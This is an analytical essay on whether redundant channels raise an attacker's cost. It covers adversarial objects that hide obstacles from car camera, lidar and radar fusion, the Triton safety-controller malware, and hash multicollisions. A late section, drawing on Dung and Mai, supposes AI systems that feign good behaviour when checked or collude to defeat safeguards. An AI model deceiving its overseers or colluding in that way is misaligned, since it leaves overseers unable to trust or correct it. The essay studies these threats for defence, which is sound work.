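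This guarantee depends on the list being complete. If the cables for both pumps ran through one room that the planners had overlooked, that room would be a target set by itself. The guarantee also depends on the attackers being no stronger than the assumed threat, and on the guards being able to stop them. Plants test their guards with mock attacks, which provide evidence that the guards can do this but don't prove it.

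### One step past the limit

The four approaches differ in how well their guarantees are supported, and in what an attacker gains by going beyond the limit.

| Design | What the attacker may do | Support for the guarantee | Just past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agreement with 3f + 1 computers | Control any f of them completely | A mathematical proof | With one more hostile computer, the sound ones may disagree |
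| Address-space partitioning | Supply any complete memory address | An informal argument, with tests | An attack that uses relative addresses may take over both variants |
| Hybrid key exchange | Break either method completely | A proof that assumes a sound hash function | An attacker who breaks both can also read old recorded traffic |
| Protection of target sets | Anything the assumed force could do | Analysis of the plant, and mock attacks | The attackers may destroy every item in a set |

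The guarantees also protect different things. Byzantine agreement and target sets keep a function working, which is what a car's brakes need. Partitioning prevents a takeover, possibly by stopping the program. Hybrid key exchange keeps a secret if either method holds, but the computers must abandon the connection if either method reports an error. It is therefore 1-out-of-2 for secrecy and 2-out-of-2 for connecting, so the second method gives an attacker who only wants to block the connection another target.

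### Who sets the limit, and what it costs

Critics can object that the limit is arbitrary. An engineer who designs for one hostile computer instead of two has in effect judged that two are too unlikely to matter, without giving a probability or any data. Cost can also influence the limit. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had dropped some weapons from a proposed revision of the design basis threat after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors thought this gave the impression that the threat reflected what the industry considered feasible to defend against.

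The objection has less force where the limit comes from the mechanism. Partitioning stops attacks that must supply a complete address. That class doesn't depend on an estimate of what attackers would probably do, and an engineer can check whether a given attack belongs to it. The limit of one broken method in a hybrid key exchange is equally clear, though users must still judge whether both might break. The number f and the size of an attacking force need outside justification, but stating them at least lets others challenge them and lets somebody else take responsibility for larger threats. US nuclear plants, for example, need not defend against attack by a foreign state, which is left to the government.

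The other objection is the resources required. Lamport and colleagues say that protection against arbitrary faults is inherently resource-intensive, and that the only way to reduce the resources needed is to assume that some kinds of failure will not happen. They reject such assumptions where a system must be extremely reliable. Running several variants is also resource-intensive. In tests by Cox and colleagues, partitioning nearly halved the number of requests a busy web server could handle. *Divide and Conquer* (Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) reports that running several variants has had little or no use outside research, partly because two variants need twice the computing power.

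Vinck and colleagues propose running several variants of only the riskiest parts of a program, such as those that handle untrusted input, and a single copy of the rest. This saves resources only if the program seldom switches between the two modes, because the variants must return to matching states each time. The approach also assumes that the unprotected parts contain no flaw an attacker can exploit.

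For a car, the largest burden may be testing. If we assume an attacker can disable either the camera channel or the radar-lidar channel, but not both, the other channel can still brake, so a 1-out-of-2 system appears to meet the requirement. But with Weast's figures, the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, which is five times as often as a human driver has an injury accident. If that channel had to meet his target of 10 million hours by itself, its developer would need 30 million hours of failure-free testing instead of 30,000. A fleet that could complete the original test in five months would need about 410 years, so the reduction in testing that justified the redundancy calculation would be lost.

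The car could reduce this burden by detecting the attack and stopping. If it stopped within a minute, the other channel would have about a 1.7 in a million chance of failing during that minute, at its average failure rate. But that rate again describes ordinary traffic, and an attacker who can disable the camera at will may wait for a scene that the radar and lidar handle badly.

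## Is there an input within reach that defeats every channel?

An attacker who can make both of a car's channels miss the same obstacle doesn't have to disable one and wait for the other to fail. It takes experiments to show whether anyone can fool both channels with a real object on a road, because the Gaussian distance bound can't show this. The best-known experiments concern cars that combine a camera with a lidar.

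### One object in front of two sensors

Many researchers regarded multi-sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a general defence because they assumed that nobody could attack all the sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) was the first study to test that assumption directly. Earlier attacks had each targeted one sensor. A sticker, for example, changes an object's colour but barely affects a lidar. An object's shape affects both camera and lidar, so Cao and colleagues searched for small changes to the shape of a common object that would hide it from both.

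They assumed an attacker who knows the perception software completely, perhaps from reverse-engineering a bought or rented car, and who can record the target road beforehand. They took the software from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, and tested four pairings of a lidar detector with a camera detector. The objects were a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. For each object, they chose 100 recorded road scenes in which the software always detected the unaltered version. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the altered object. This is the joint failure of a 1-out-of-2 system, so no rule for combining the two detectors' outputs could have revealed the object.

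The altered cone and bench escaped both detectors in every scene, and the toy car did so in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pairing. The alterations moved each surface point by about 3.4 centimetres on average. Random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the search for effective changes explains the result better than their size. A shape designed for one pairing worked on another about 75% of the time. An attacker may therefore succeed without full knowledge of the system, although some pairings shared a detector.

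Cao and colleagues also printed altered objects and recorded them with real sensors.

| Test | Sensors | Detections of the ordinary object | Misses of the altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-centimetre cube on a real road | Lidar | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Small cone on a model road | Camera and lidar | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |

The first test did not include a camera because the team lost access to the car. The second used a phone camera and a cone less than a sixth of the normal size. In the final test, Apollo drove a simulated car at 30 kilometres per hour towards full-size cones. It stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100.

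These results show that someone can make shapes that fall within the common failure region of the tested software. Cao and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on a working automated car because of the cost and danger. The experiments also did not cover radar or software that merges the sensors in a single neural network.

### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues expected radar to make their attack harder but not impossible. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on a real car with a camera, a lidar and a radar. They repeatedly drove it towards a parked car, from 30 metres away to 5. In ordinary conditions, the lidar missed the parked car in 3% of frames, the camera in 1%, and the radar in almost none. After they placed two panels totalling about a quarter of a square metre near the parked car, all three sensors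 missed it in 90% of frames.

Multiplying the ordinary miss rates for the lidar and camera would give a joint miss rate of 3 in 10,000. The joint miss rate under attack is 3,000 times as high. Zhu and colleagues counted the parked car as detected if any one sensor found it, so the rate under attack also applies to a car with separate camera and radar-lidar channels, provided each sensor has its own detector.

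The attack was weaker at close range. The sensors never detected the parked car beyond 15 metres, but at least one detected it in 24% of frames within 10 metres. When Zhu and colleagues fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the self-driving car still crashed in both scenes they tried. Like Cao and colleagues, they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software. Their speed tests went no faster than 20 miles per hour. They also chose the locations, as an attacker could.

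Radar did help against attacks that were not designed to fool it. In a simulation based on 100 recorded scenes, Zhu and colleagues tested an object that other researchers had designed to hide a car from a camera and a lidar. The camera missed the car 99% of the time and the lidar 49%, but the radar always detected the car, so the attack never succeeded. Zhu and colleagues' own panels, designed to fool the radar too, hid the car from all three sensors in 94% of the same scenes.

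Sensors that use different physics share fewer failure conditions, but they still share some. Many things that disturb one of the three signals (light, laser pulses or radio waves) leave another intact, so each additional kind of sensor reduces the conditions under which all of them fail. But all three signals come from the same scene, and an attacker who makes an object can choose its shape, colour, material and position together.

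The difference in physics between the sensors may even help the attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that changing one property of the panels mainly affected one sensor, while changing another mainly affected a different sensor. An attacker can therefore adjust the object for the radar without undoing much of its effect on the camera. Accidents seldom produce the right combination of properties, but an attacker can search for it almost one property at a time.

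### Sensors that share one network

In much recent software, a single neural network receives all the sensors' data and learns how much weight to give each, instead of each sensor having its own detector. Cui, Tan and colleagues (*AdvMTO*, 2026) rebuilt Cao and colleagues' attack for two such networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. They optimised the shape of a traffic cone separately for each network and inserted the cone into recorded drives. The attack hid the cone from BEVFusion in 3% of cases and from DeepInteraction in 73%.

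Cui and colleagues then designed a new attack for these networks, which changed the cone's colouring as well as its shape and allowed for the networks' use of earlier lidar scans. It succeeded in 81% of cases against BEVFusion, up from 3% for the earlier attack, and in 100% against DeepInteraction. All of these tests took place on a computer, and Cui and colleagues leave printed objects and real sensors to future work. Even so, the results show that a network can withstand one attack tailored to it and still fail against another.

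A merged network may also fail when the attacker deceives only one sensor. When Cui and colleagues gave DeepInteraction altered camera images and left the lidar data untouched, its average confidence in the cone fell from 0.54 to 0.05. They counted a cone as hidden if confidence fell below 0.3. Cheng, Choi and colleagues likewise attacked camera-lidar networks through the camera alone in *FUSION IS NOT ENOUGH*.

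The same weakness appears in systems that combine cameras with radar. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five such systems. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image badly degraded the results, while disturbing the radar had much less effect. They attribute this to the systems' heavy reliance on detailed camera images.

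None of these merged systems is a true 1-out-of-2 arrangement, in which an intact radar-lidar channel could still have applied the brakes. This favours the separate channels that Weast and Mobileye describe, even for readers who reject their multiplication, because an attacker must deceive both channels. Zhu and colleagues managed to do so, but it is plainly harder than deceiving one.

### Tests on commercial cars

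Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call attacks on the sensor fusion process "relatively under-explored". They reviewed 48 studies of attacks on automated cars' perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attacked systems that combine sensors, and three of those manipulated just one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests.

Khan and colleagues explain the gap partly by the expensive equipment and precise timing that a coordinated attack may need. They also say that manufacturers rarely let academics see how their cars combine sensor data, and that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding more sensors without testing whether that would stop the attack. Because so few people have looked, the absence of a published attack on a particular car is weak evidence that none exists.

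There is better evidence on how well single-sensor attacks work against commercial cars, and much of it favours the manufacturers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks that use stickers to hide road signs from a camera and tested them on four car models from leading US brands, using stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack design, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time on certain functions of certain cars, so an attack can be reliable against one model even when the average success rate is low.

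The attacker in these tests didn't know the cars' software and had to design the stickers using publicly available models, which probably explains part of the drop. Wang and colleagues found another likely cause. Once a car had recognised a sign, it kept the sign in memory until it had driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise it.

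Suppose a car has 20 chances to read a sign and remembers any sign it detects. An attack that hides the sign with probability 95% each time must work all 20 times. If the chances were independent, the probability of that would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A false sign has to fool the car only once, so with a 5% chance each time, it would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Wang and colleagues calculated that some published hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a car with this kind of memory, even if the attacker knew the software.

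These results concern reading signs with a camera, so they don't automatically apply to detecting obstacles with several sensors. A car can safely remember a sign because it stays in place, but a detected obstacle may move or turn out to be a false alarm. According to Zhu and colleagues, Apollo and Autoware ignore an obstacle until they have detected it several times within a short period. In their tests this rule helped the attacker, because the software could dismiss the few frames in which a sensor did detect the parked car.

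### From a missed obstacle to a crash

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) studied how long an obstacle must stay hidden to cause a crash. They tested automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, in a simulated car that relied on lidar. They made the lidar's software produce the kinds of error that attacks cause, rather than reproducing particular attacks.

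Without these errors, the simulated car had no collisions in motorway traffic. When the car in front vanished from its perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the simulated car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controllers treated the reappearing car as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the false obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

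The simulated car had no second channel, so its crash rates don't apply to a car whose camera can also trigger braking. But if an attack hides an obstacle from every sensor, the controllers receive the same misleading information as in this study, and a half-second gap may be enough to cause a crash.

Ganiuly and colleagues report that simple changes to the controllers reduced both kinds of harm. The car can slow down when its perception becomes unstable, and it can wait for an obstacle to persist briefly before braking hard. Waiting helps against false obstacles, but it gives an attacker trying to hide a real one a little more time. Neither change would help against Cao and colleagues' cone. The simulated Apollo car missed the cone in every frame, so its perception never became unstable.

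### Checking one sensor against another

Another defence is to compare the sensors and treat a physical contradiction as a possible attack, such as when a lidar reports a solid object where the camera shows empty road. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that mislead lidar, considers this kind of monitor and warns that a simple version would cause dangerous false alarms. In low light, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, and the monitor might then discard the only correct warning. Conversely, a reflective road sign can be obvious to a camera but return few laser pulses to the lidar.

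The check also fails if the attacker can deceive every sensor it compares. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) discusses this for cars that check radio messages against their own sensors. It recommends either hardware that verifies each sensor's output or sensors an attacker can't reach by the same route.

Some attacks are designed to make the sensors agree. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes one that adds false lidar points consistent with the camera image. The attack deceived six perception systems, some of which used only lidar, and three specialised defences failed to detect it. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) put matching false objects into camera and lidar data from 400 recorded scenes and deceived the perception software in 85.5% of attempts. Khan inserted the objects directly into the data, so the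 figure doesn't reflect the difficulty of producing the same effects with roadside equipment.

Hiding an object from both detectors doesn't require forged evidence. If the camera and lidar software both miss a cone, both report a clear road, and comparing their reports does not reveal the error. Comparing the raw data might work better. Cao and colleagues' cone still reflected laser pulses, but the lidar software failed to recognise it. A monitor that stopped for any unexplained solid object in the lane could have caught it, though it would also stop for harmless debris. Such a monitor could not have relied on the radar in Zhu and colleagues' test, because the echo had become too weak to stand out from the background. A more sensitive radar would react to trees and lamp posts.

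Checks of this kind are a second line of defence against attacks from inside a sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which concerns malicious software in a lidar, gives priority to protecting the sensor itself, for instance by accepting only software that the manufacturer has signed. Such protection does not stop an attack that uses an object in the road, because an uncompromised lidar will measure the object correctly.

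### What would settle it for one car

One repeatable attack on a car proves that its common failure region contains an input an attacker can produce. No number of failed attacks can prove the opposite, but failures are much better evidence when well-funded testers who know the software have tried many methods. Cui and colleagues' 3% came from a single method that changed only the cone's shape, so it is weak evidence of how BEVFusion would fare against other methods.

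Such tests should cover the whole car as sold, from the sensors to the brakes, because memory, tracking and braking rules all affect the outcome. Small differences in a simulation also matter. For the same altered cone, Cui and colleagues measured attack success rates between 59% and 82% against BEVFusion, depending on how they filled in the earlier lidar scans. Testers should also state what they knew about the system and how long they searched for an attack. Results are currently hard to compare because companies use different criteria for security testing, according to practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025).

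Testers can also start from the consequences of errors. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction, and in about half of them gave the driving software false information about its surroundings. Failing to detect a vehicle was one of the errors that significantly raised the odds of a collision. A manufacturer can use this method to learn which errors would be dangerous, whatever their cause, but not whether anyone is able to cause them.

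The alternative is to prove that the failure regions are disjoint for a stated class of attack, as the designers of program variants tried to do. For a car with separate channels, a simple argument covers attacks that change only what the camera receives. The radar and lidar still receive the same signals, so their channel will brake if it would have braked without the attack. To use this argument, the manufacturer needs evidence that the attack leaves those signals unchanged and that the channels share no processing. It must also limit the claim to scenes that the radar-lidar channel handles correctly by itself.

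A solid object falls outside that class because it changes all the signals together. A proof would have to establish limits on how each channel's software responds to every permitted change in the object. In 2021, Cao and colleagues wrote that methods for proving such limits dealt with small digital changes to images, and that extending them to three-dimensional objects was an open problem. The survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that researchers have since proved guarantees for some systems that combine sensors. To rely on such a guarantee against an attack like Cao and colleagues', a manufacturer would have to show that it covers changes of a few centimetres in the shape of a traffic cone, as both the camera and the lidar record them.

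## Does each extra channel raise the attacker's cost?

Even if some input defeats every channel, an extra channel may be worth having because the attacker must work harder to find that input. How much harder depends on whether the attacker can work on the channels one at a time.

A thief needs at most 100 tries to open a bicycle lock with one dial numbered from 0 to 99. A second dial multiplies that by 100, to 10,000, if the lock gives no sign until both dials are right. If each dial clicks at its correct number, the second dial only doubles the maximum to 200, because the thief can finish one dial before starting on the other. If the owner set both dials to the same number and the thief knows it, the maximum stays at 100.

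An engineer who multiplies the effort needed to defeat each of two channels to estimate the effort of defeating both is assuming that the attacker can't tell when only one has been defeated. Attacks on real systems have often taken far less effort than this estimate.

### One change to three processors

Refineries and chemical plants often have a safety controller, a computer that shuts the process down when conditions such as pressure become dangerous. Schneider Electric's Triconex controller has three processors in a 2-out-of-3 arrangement. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, all three run the same logic and vote on every output. If one processor's output differs from that of the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This prevents a random fault in one processor, such as a flipped bit, from causing a wrong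 safety decision.

Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) describes how intruders installed malware, which researchers named Triton or Trisis, on Triconex controllers at a Saudi refinery in 2017. The intruders entered the company's network through a badly configured firewall and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one controller, which stopped the refinery for a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault. On 4 August six controllers shut down, and the refinery lost another ten days and about $938,000 in revenue. Investigators found the malware after this second shutdown.

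The US authorities later charged a Russian programmer over the attack. According to the indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while it appeared to operate normally. Voting does not protect against this, because if all three processors run the same altered logic, they agree with each other. Defeating three therefore takes about as much effort as defeating one.

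Repeating the attack within the refinery would also have taken little extra work. Dragos found that the malware dealt with one controller each time it ran, so an attacker who had developed it could run it again for the next controller. Using it at another plant would have taken much more work, even against the same model of controller, because engineers write the safety logic for each plant's own process. The differences between plants therefore add far more work for an attacker than the extra processors inside each controller do.

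Redundant processors do make some other attacks harder. MITRE's *Implement Redundant Processing and Memory* covers attacks that physically disturb a computer to flip bits in its memory or cause errors in its calculations. These disturbances are partly random, so they are unlikely to affect most of the copies in the same way. However, a determined attacker might disturb several processors at once.

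### Credit for the check that failed

The August shutdown happened because the redundant processors compared their application code as well as their outputs. The security firm FireEye, quoted by CircleID (2017), reported that the controllers shut down when "application code between redundant processing units failed a validation check". The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Andrew Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity, says in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not shut down.

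Redundancy exposed this clumsy attack, since a single processor would have had no second copy to compare itself with. But the vote did not make it harder to write logic that all three processors would accept, and a competent change that left the copies consistent might have passed the same check.

Exposure also depends on what people do after a shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August incident, says in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the June investigation included mechanical and engineering analysis but not security analysis. The controller had stopped the plant safely, but the intruders kept their access for another two months.

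A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt to alter the controller succeeds unnoticed with probability s and otherwise shuts the plant down. After a shutdown, investigators find and remove the attacker with probability r. If they don't, the attacker tries again. Each attempt therefore ends in success with probability s, in discovery with probability (1−s)r, or in another attempt, so

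P(the attacker eventually succeeds) = s / (s + (1−s)r)

Let s be 10%. If investigators find the attacker after every shutdown, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. The success rate rises to 18% if they find the attacker after half of all shutdowns, and to 53% if they do so after one in ten. If they never look for an attacker, the attack is certain to succeed eventually.

The model's assumption that s stays fixed favors the defenders, because attackers learn from failure. FireEye's researchers, quoted by TechTarget, noted that the intruders could easily have stopped the plant but instead tried several times to deliver working logic. According to the FBI, the intruders broke into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the plant had responded.

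A sensitive check also helps an attacker who only wants to stop production. Dragos considered a shutdown much easier to cause than physical damage, since almost any noticeable change to the safety system could lead to one. For a refinery, losing ten days of production is far better than risking an explosion, but for a car in a fast lane, stopping whenever its channels disagree may itself be dangerous.

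Other precautions would have hindered the attacker more than an extra processor would. The controller has a physical key, which somebody had left in the position that allows programming. In the "run" position, it would have blocked arbitrary changes to the logic of all three processors. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) also recommends pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays. A mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the software does, so an attacker who controls every processor would still have to defeat the valve.

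The same reasoning applies to a car. If one update server can replace the software in both the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel, an attacker who takes over that server may defeat both with no more effort than defeating one. Using different sensors doesn't make that attack any harder.

### Two hash functions that share nothing

The refinery's processors shared their logic. Even when channels have nothing in common, the effort needed to defeat them all is not necessarily the product of the efforts needed to defeat each one, as an engineer might hope. Cryptography offers a clear counterexample.

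A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value, its fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint instead of the whole message. Anyone who finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, may therefore be able to get a signature on a harmless message and attach it to a harmful one.

With an ideal 128-bit hash function, finding a collision takes about 2⁶⁴ steps. That many messages form about 2¹²⁷ pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, so a match is reasonably likely. Joining the outputs of two such functions, F and G, gives a 256-bit fingerprint, and a collision must match on both halves. For an ideal 256-bit function, finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, the product of the step counts for F and G alone.

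Many cryptographers expected roughly this much security if F and G were independent. In 2004, Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, proved them wrong. His attack needs only one of the functions, say F, to be iterated. An iterated function cuts a message into blocks and processes them in order, keeping a running value that changes with each block. The attack works as follows:

1. Starting from F's fixed initial value, find two different blocks that lead to the same running value. This takes about 2⁶⁴ steps.
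2. Starting from that running value, find two more blocks that lead to a common value. Either of the first two blocks can precede either of these, so there are now four messages with the same F fingerprint.
3. Continue until there are 64 pairs of blocks. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2⁶⁴ different messages, all with the same F fingerprint, at a cost of 64 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁰ steps.
4. Compute G for these messages until two of them match. By the birthday calculation above, 2⁶⁴ messages are enough, and the matching pair already agrees on F.

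If G is iterated too, the last stage adds only about 2⁶⁴ steps, because many of the messages start with the same blocks and the attacker can reuse the work. If G is an ideal function with no internal structure to exploit, the attacker must process all 64 blocks of every message, which takes another 2⁷⁰ steps and brings the total to 2⁷¹.

The second function therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 64, or by 128 if it is ideal, instead of by 18 billion billion. An attacker who needed one hour to find a collision in F alone could defeat an iterated pair in under three days. If the work needed for each function multiplied, defeating the pair would take about two million billion years. A third iterated function would multiply the work by about 64 again.

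A related attack takes almost exactly the sum of the steps needed for F and G separately. Suppose the attacker wants a message that matches a given 256-bit fingerprint. The attacker uses the same trick with 128 pairs of blocks to prepare 2¹²⁸ messages that all reach one running value in F, which takes 2⁷¹ steps. Finding a last block that brings F to its target takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and searching the prepared messages for one that also matches on G takes about as many again. The total is about 2¹²⁸ + 2¹²⁸ = 2¹²⁹ steps, whereas the product would have been 2²⁵⁶.

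The attack does not require F and G to share a weakness. G can be ideal and unrelated to F, in which case a random pair of messages collides on F and G independently. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives the correct probability that a random pair collides on both, but not the amount of work an attacker needs to find such a pair.

Joux could not find a published scheme that his attack broke. One likely candidate was an extended version of the hash function RIPEMD, which ran two chains of calculation side by side. But its designers had recommended swapping part of the running values between the chains after each round, which defeats the attack because the attacker can no longer collect collisions in one chain while ignoring the other. Safety engineers usually try to keep channels apart, but here a link between them makes the attacker's search harder. Hoch and Shamir later extended the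 attack in *Breaking the ICE*, finding multicollisions in hash functions that expand the message before processing it.

### When the costs would multiply

Joux's attack works because once the attacker has found one collision in F, further ones are extremely cheap. The same consideration applies to any pair of channels. Let f be the fraction of the ways to defeat channel A that also defeat channel B. An attacker who collects ways to defeat A and tries each on B needs about 1/f of them, so

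cost ≈ cost of finding 1/f ways to defeat A + (1/f) × cost of one trial on B

If f is tiny and each new way to defeat A costs as much as the first, the total cost is close to a product. If new ways cost almost nothing, the total may be close to a sum. In the Triton attack, f was close to 1 because a change to the program reached all three processors.

Evidence that two channels rarely fail together in ordinary use can suggest that f is small, but it doesn't show how quickly an attacker who has found one way to defeat A can find another. Even a very low f does not guarantee that an attack takes much effort, because the formula describes only one strategy and the attacker may have a better one. Zhu and colleagues, for example, designed their panels for camera, lidar and radar together, rather than searching through objects that fool a camera and a lidar until one also worked on radar.

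### Flaws that operating systems share

Diversity between channels can still force an attacker to develop more than one exploit. The best-known evidence is a study of operating systems by Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?* It used the US National Vulnerability Database to count the known flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems over about 15 years. More than half of the 55 possible pairs had at most one flaw in common, once the study excluded flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit remotely.

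For many of these pairs, then, an attacker who can defeat one system would probably need a different method to defeat the other, which makes the pair harder to attack than two identical copies. But the attacker can develop and test each method separately, so the total effort is the sum of the effort for each. If the two systems are equally secure, adding the second roughly doubles the attacker's effort.

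The counts are limited evidence of how much effort an attacker needs. The database records only flaws that somebody found and reported, and two systems with no known flaw in common may share one that only an attacker knows about. The counts also don't measure how much work each flaw takes to find or exploit. Some attacks bypass the differences between systems. The intruders at the Saudi refinery used stolen administrator passwords on their way to the safety system, and a stolen password can open two different operating systems if the same administrator looks after both.

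Software written by AI models may have more flaws in common than these older figures suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Ghanem points out that two organisationally separate companies may have the same blind spots because they license the same model. A car manufacturer that buys its camera software and its radar-lidar software from different suppliers would need to ask which models wrote the code.

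### How long a cost estimate lasts

Every estimate of an attacker's cost depends on the best method known at the time. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

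Halving the key strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. With 128-bit strength, the work would fall from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no harm, but two years without a successful attack had been a poor guide to how much effort the next search for one would take.

The $100,000 was the cost of finding the weakness, not of forging a signature. Once a method is public, later attackers pay only to use it. Suppose an engineer estimates that two channels would cost $10 million each to defeat, or $20 million in total. If somebody publishes a method that defeats the second channel for $100,000, the total falls to $10.1 million, and the second channel adds only 1% to the cost of defeating the first. The system's ordinary failure rate would not change, so the engineer would see no warning in its accident records.

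Searching for software flaws has also become cheap. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems worked on real open-source software without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. If a designer relies on two diverse channels because skilled people need months to find a flaw in each, the designer should check whether that is still true.

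An outdated estimate of the effort needed to defeat one channel does less harm when the design does not depend on multiplying the efforts for each channel. A system that required both a HAWK signature and an established one would still have been at least as hard to defeat as the established scheme, for the same reason that a hybrid key exchange is as strong as its stronger component.

### The same question about AI safety techniques

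Developers of advanced AI systems also rely on several safeguards in case one fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions.

They consider seven failure modes:

- developers may be unwilling to accept the cost of a technique
- AI capabilities may grow too far or too suddenly
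- a system may learn early in training to feign good behaviour
- AI systems may collude
- training on a narrow task may cause bad behaviour in general
- checking an answer may be no easier than producing it
- a system may draw dangerous lessons from its safety training

The table gives their judgement of how many apply to each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
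|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the system's answers, and training rewards good ratings | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong system learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts inside the system | 2 | 0 |
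| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker systems, and training combines their skills | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques, which developers can most easily add to current training methods, share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only one, dangerous generalisation from safety training. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

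Only part of Dung and Mai's analysis concerns deliberate attack. In deception and collusion, the AI system is the adversary. A system that behaves well whenever people are checking chooses the conditions under which the safeguards fail, much as an attacker chooses an input. Someone could also deliberately cause bad behaviour by training a system on a narrow harmful task. Nobody chooses the other conditions, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, to defeat a safeguard. Dung and Mai do not estimate how much more effort an outsider, or a deceptive system, would need to defeat two techniques instead of one. Their table can help researchers choose which pairs to test, but two techniques with no failure mode in common might still be easy to defeat one after the other.

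### Measuring the added cost

Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether two AI models that play different roles, such as writing code and checking it, fail independently:

ρ = observed rate of joint failure / product of the separate failure rates

If a model writes flawed code 10% of the time and a checker misses 20% of flaws, we would expect 2% of programs to contain a flaw that escapes if the two failures were independent. If the observed rate is 6%, then ρ, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected one, is 3. Ghanem defines these rates for ordinary operation, so ρ measures correlation but not how much work an attack takes. In Joux's example with an ideal G, ρ is 1 for random pairs of messages, yet breaking both functions together takes far less work than the product of the work needed to break each one.

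A direct measurement would compare what an attacker spends with and without the extra channel:

cost multiplier = cost of defeating A and B together / cost of defeating A alone

A car manufacturer could hire testers of similar skill and divide them at random into two groups. One group would try to make the camera channel miss an obstacle, and the other would try to make both channels miss it. Both groups would have the same access and tools and would record their hours, money and trials on the car. If the second group needed hardly more of these than the first, the extra channel would have little value against that kind of attacker, however much it helped against accidental failures.

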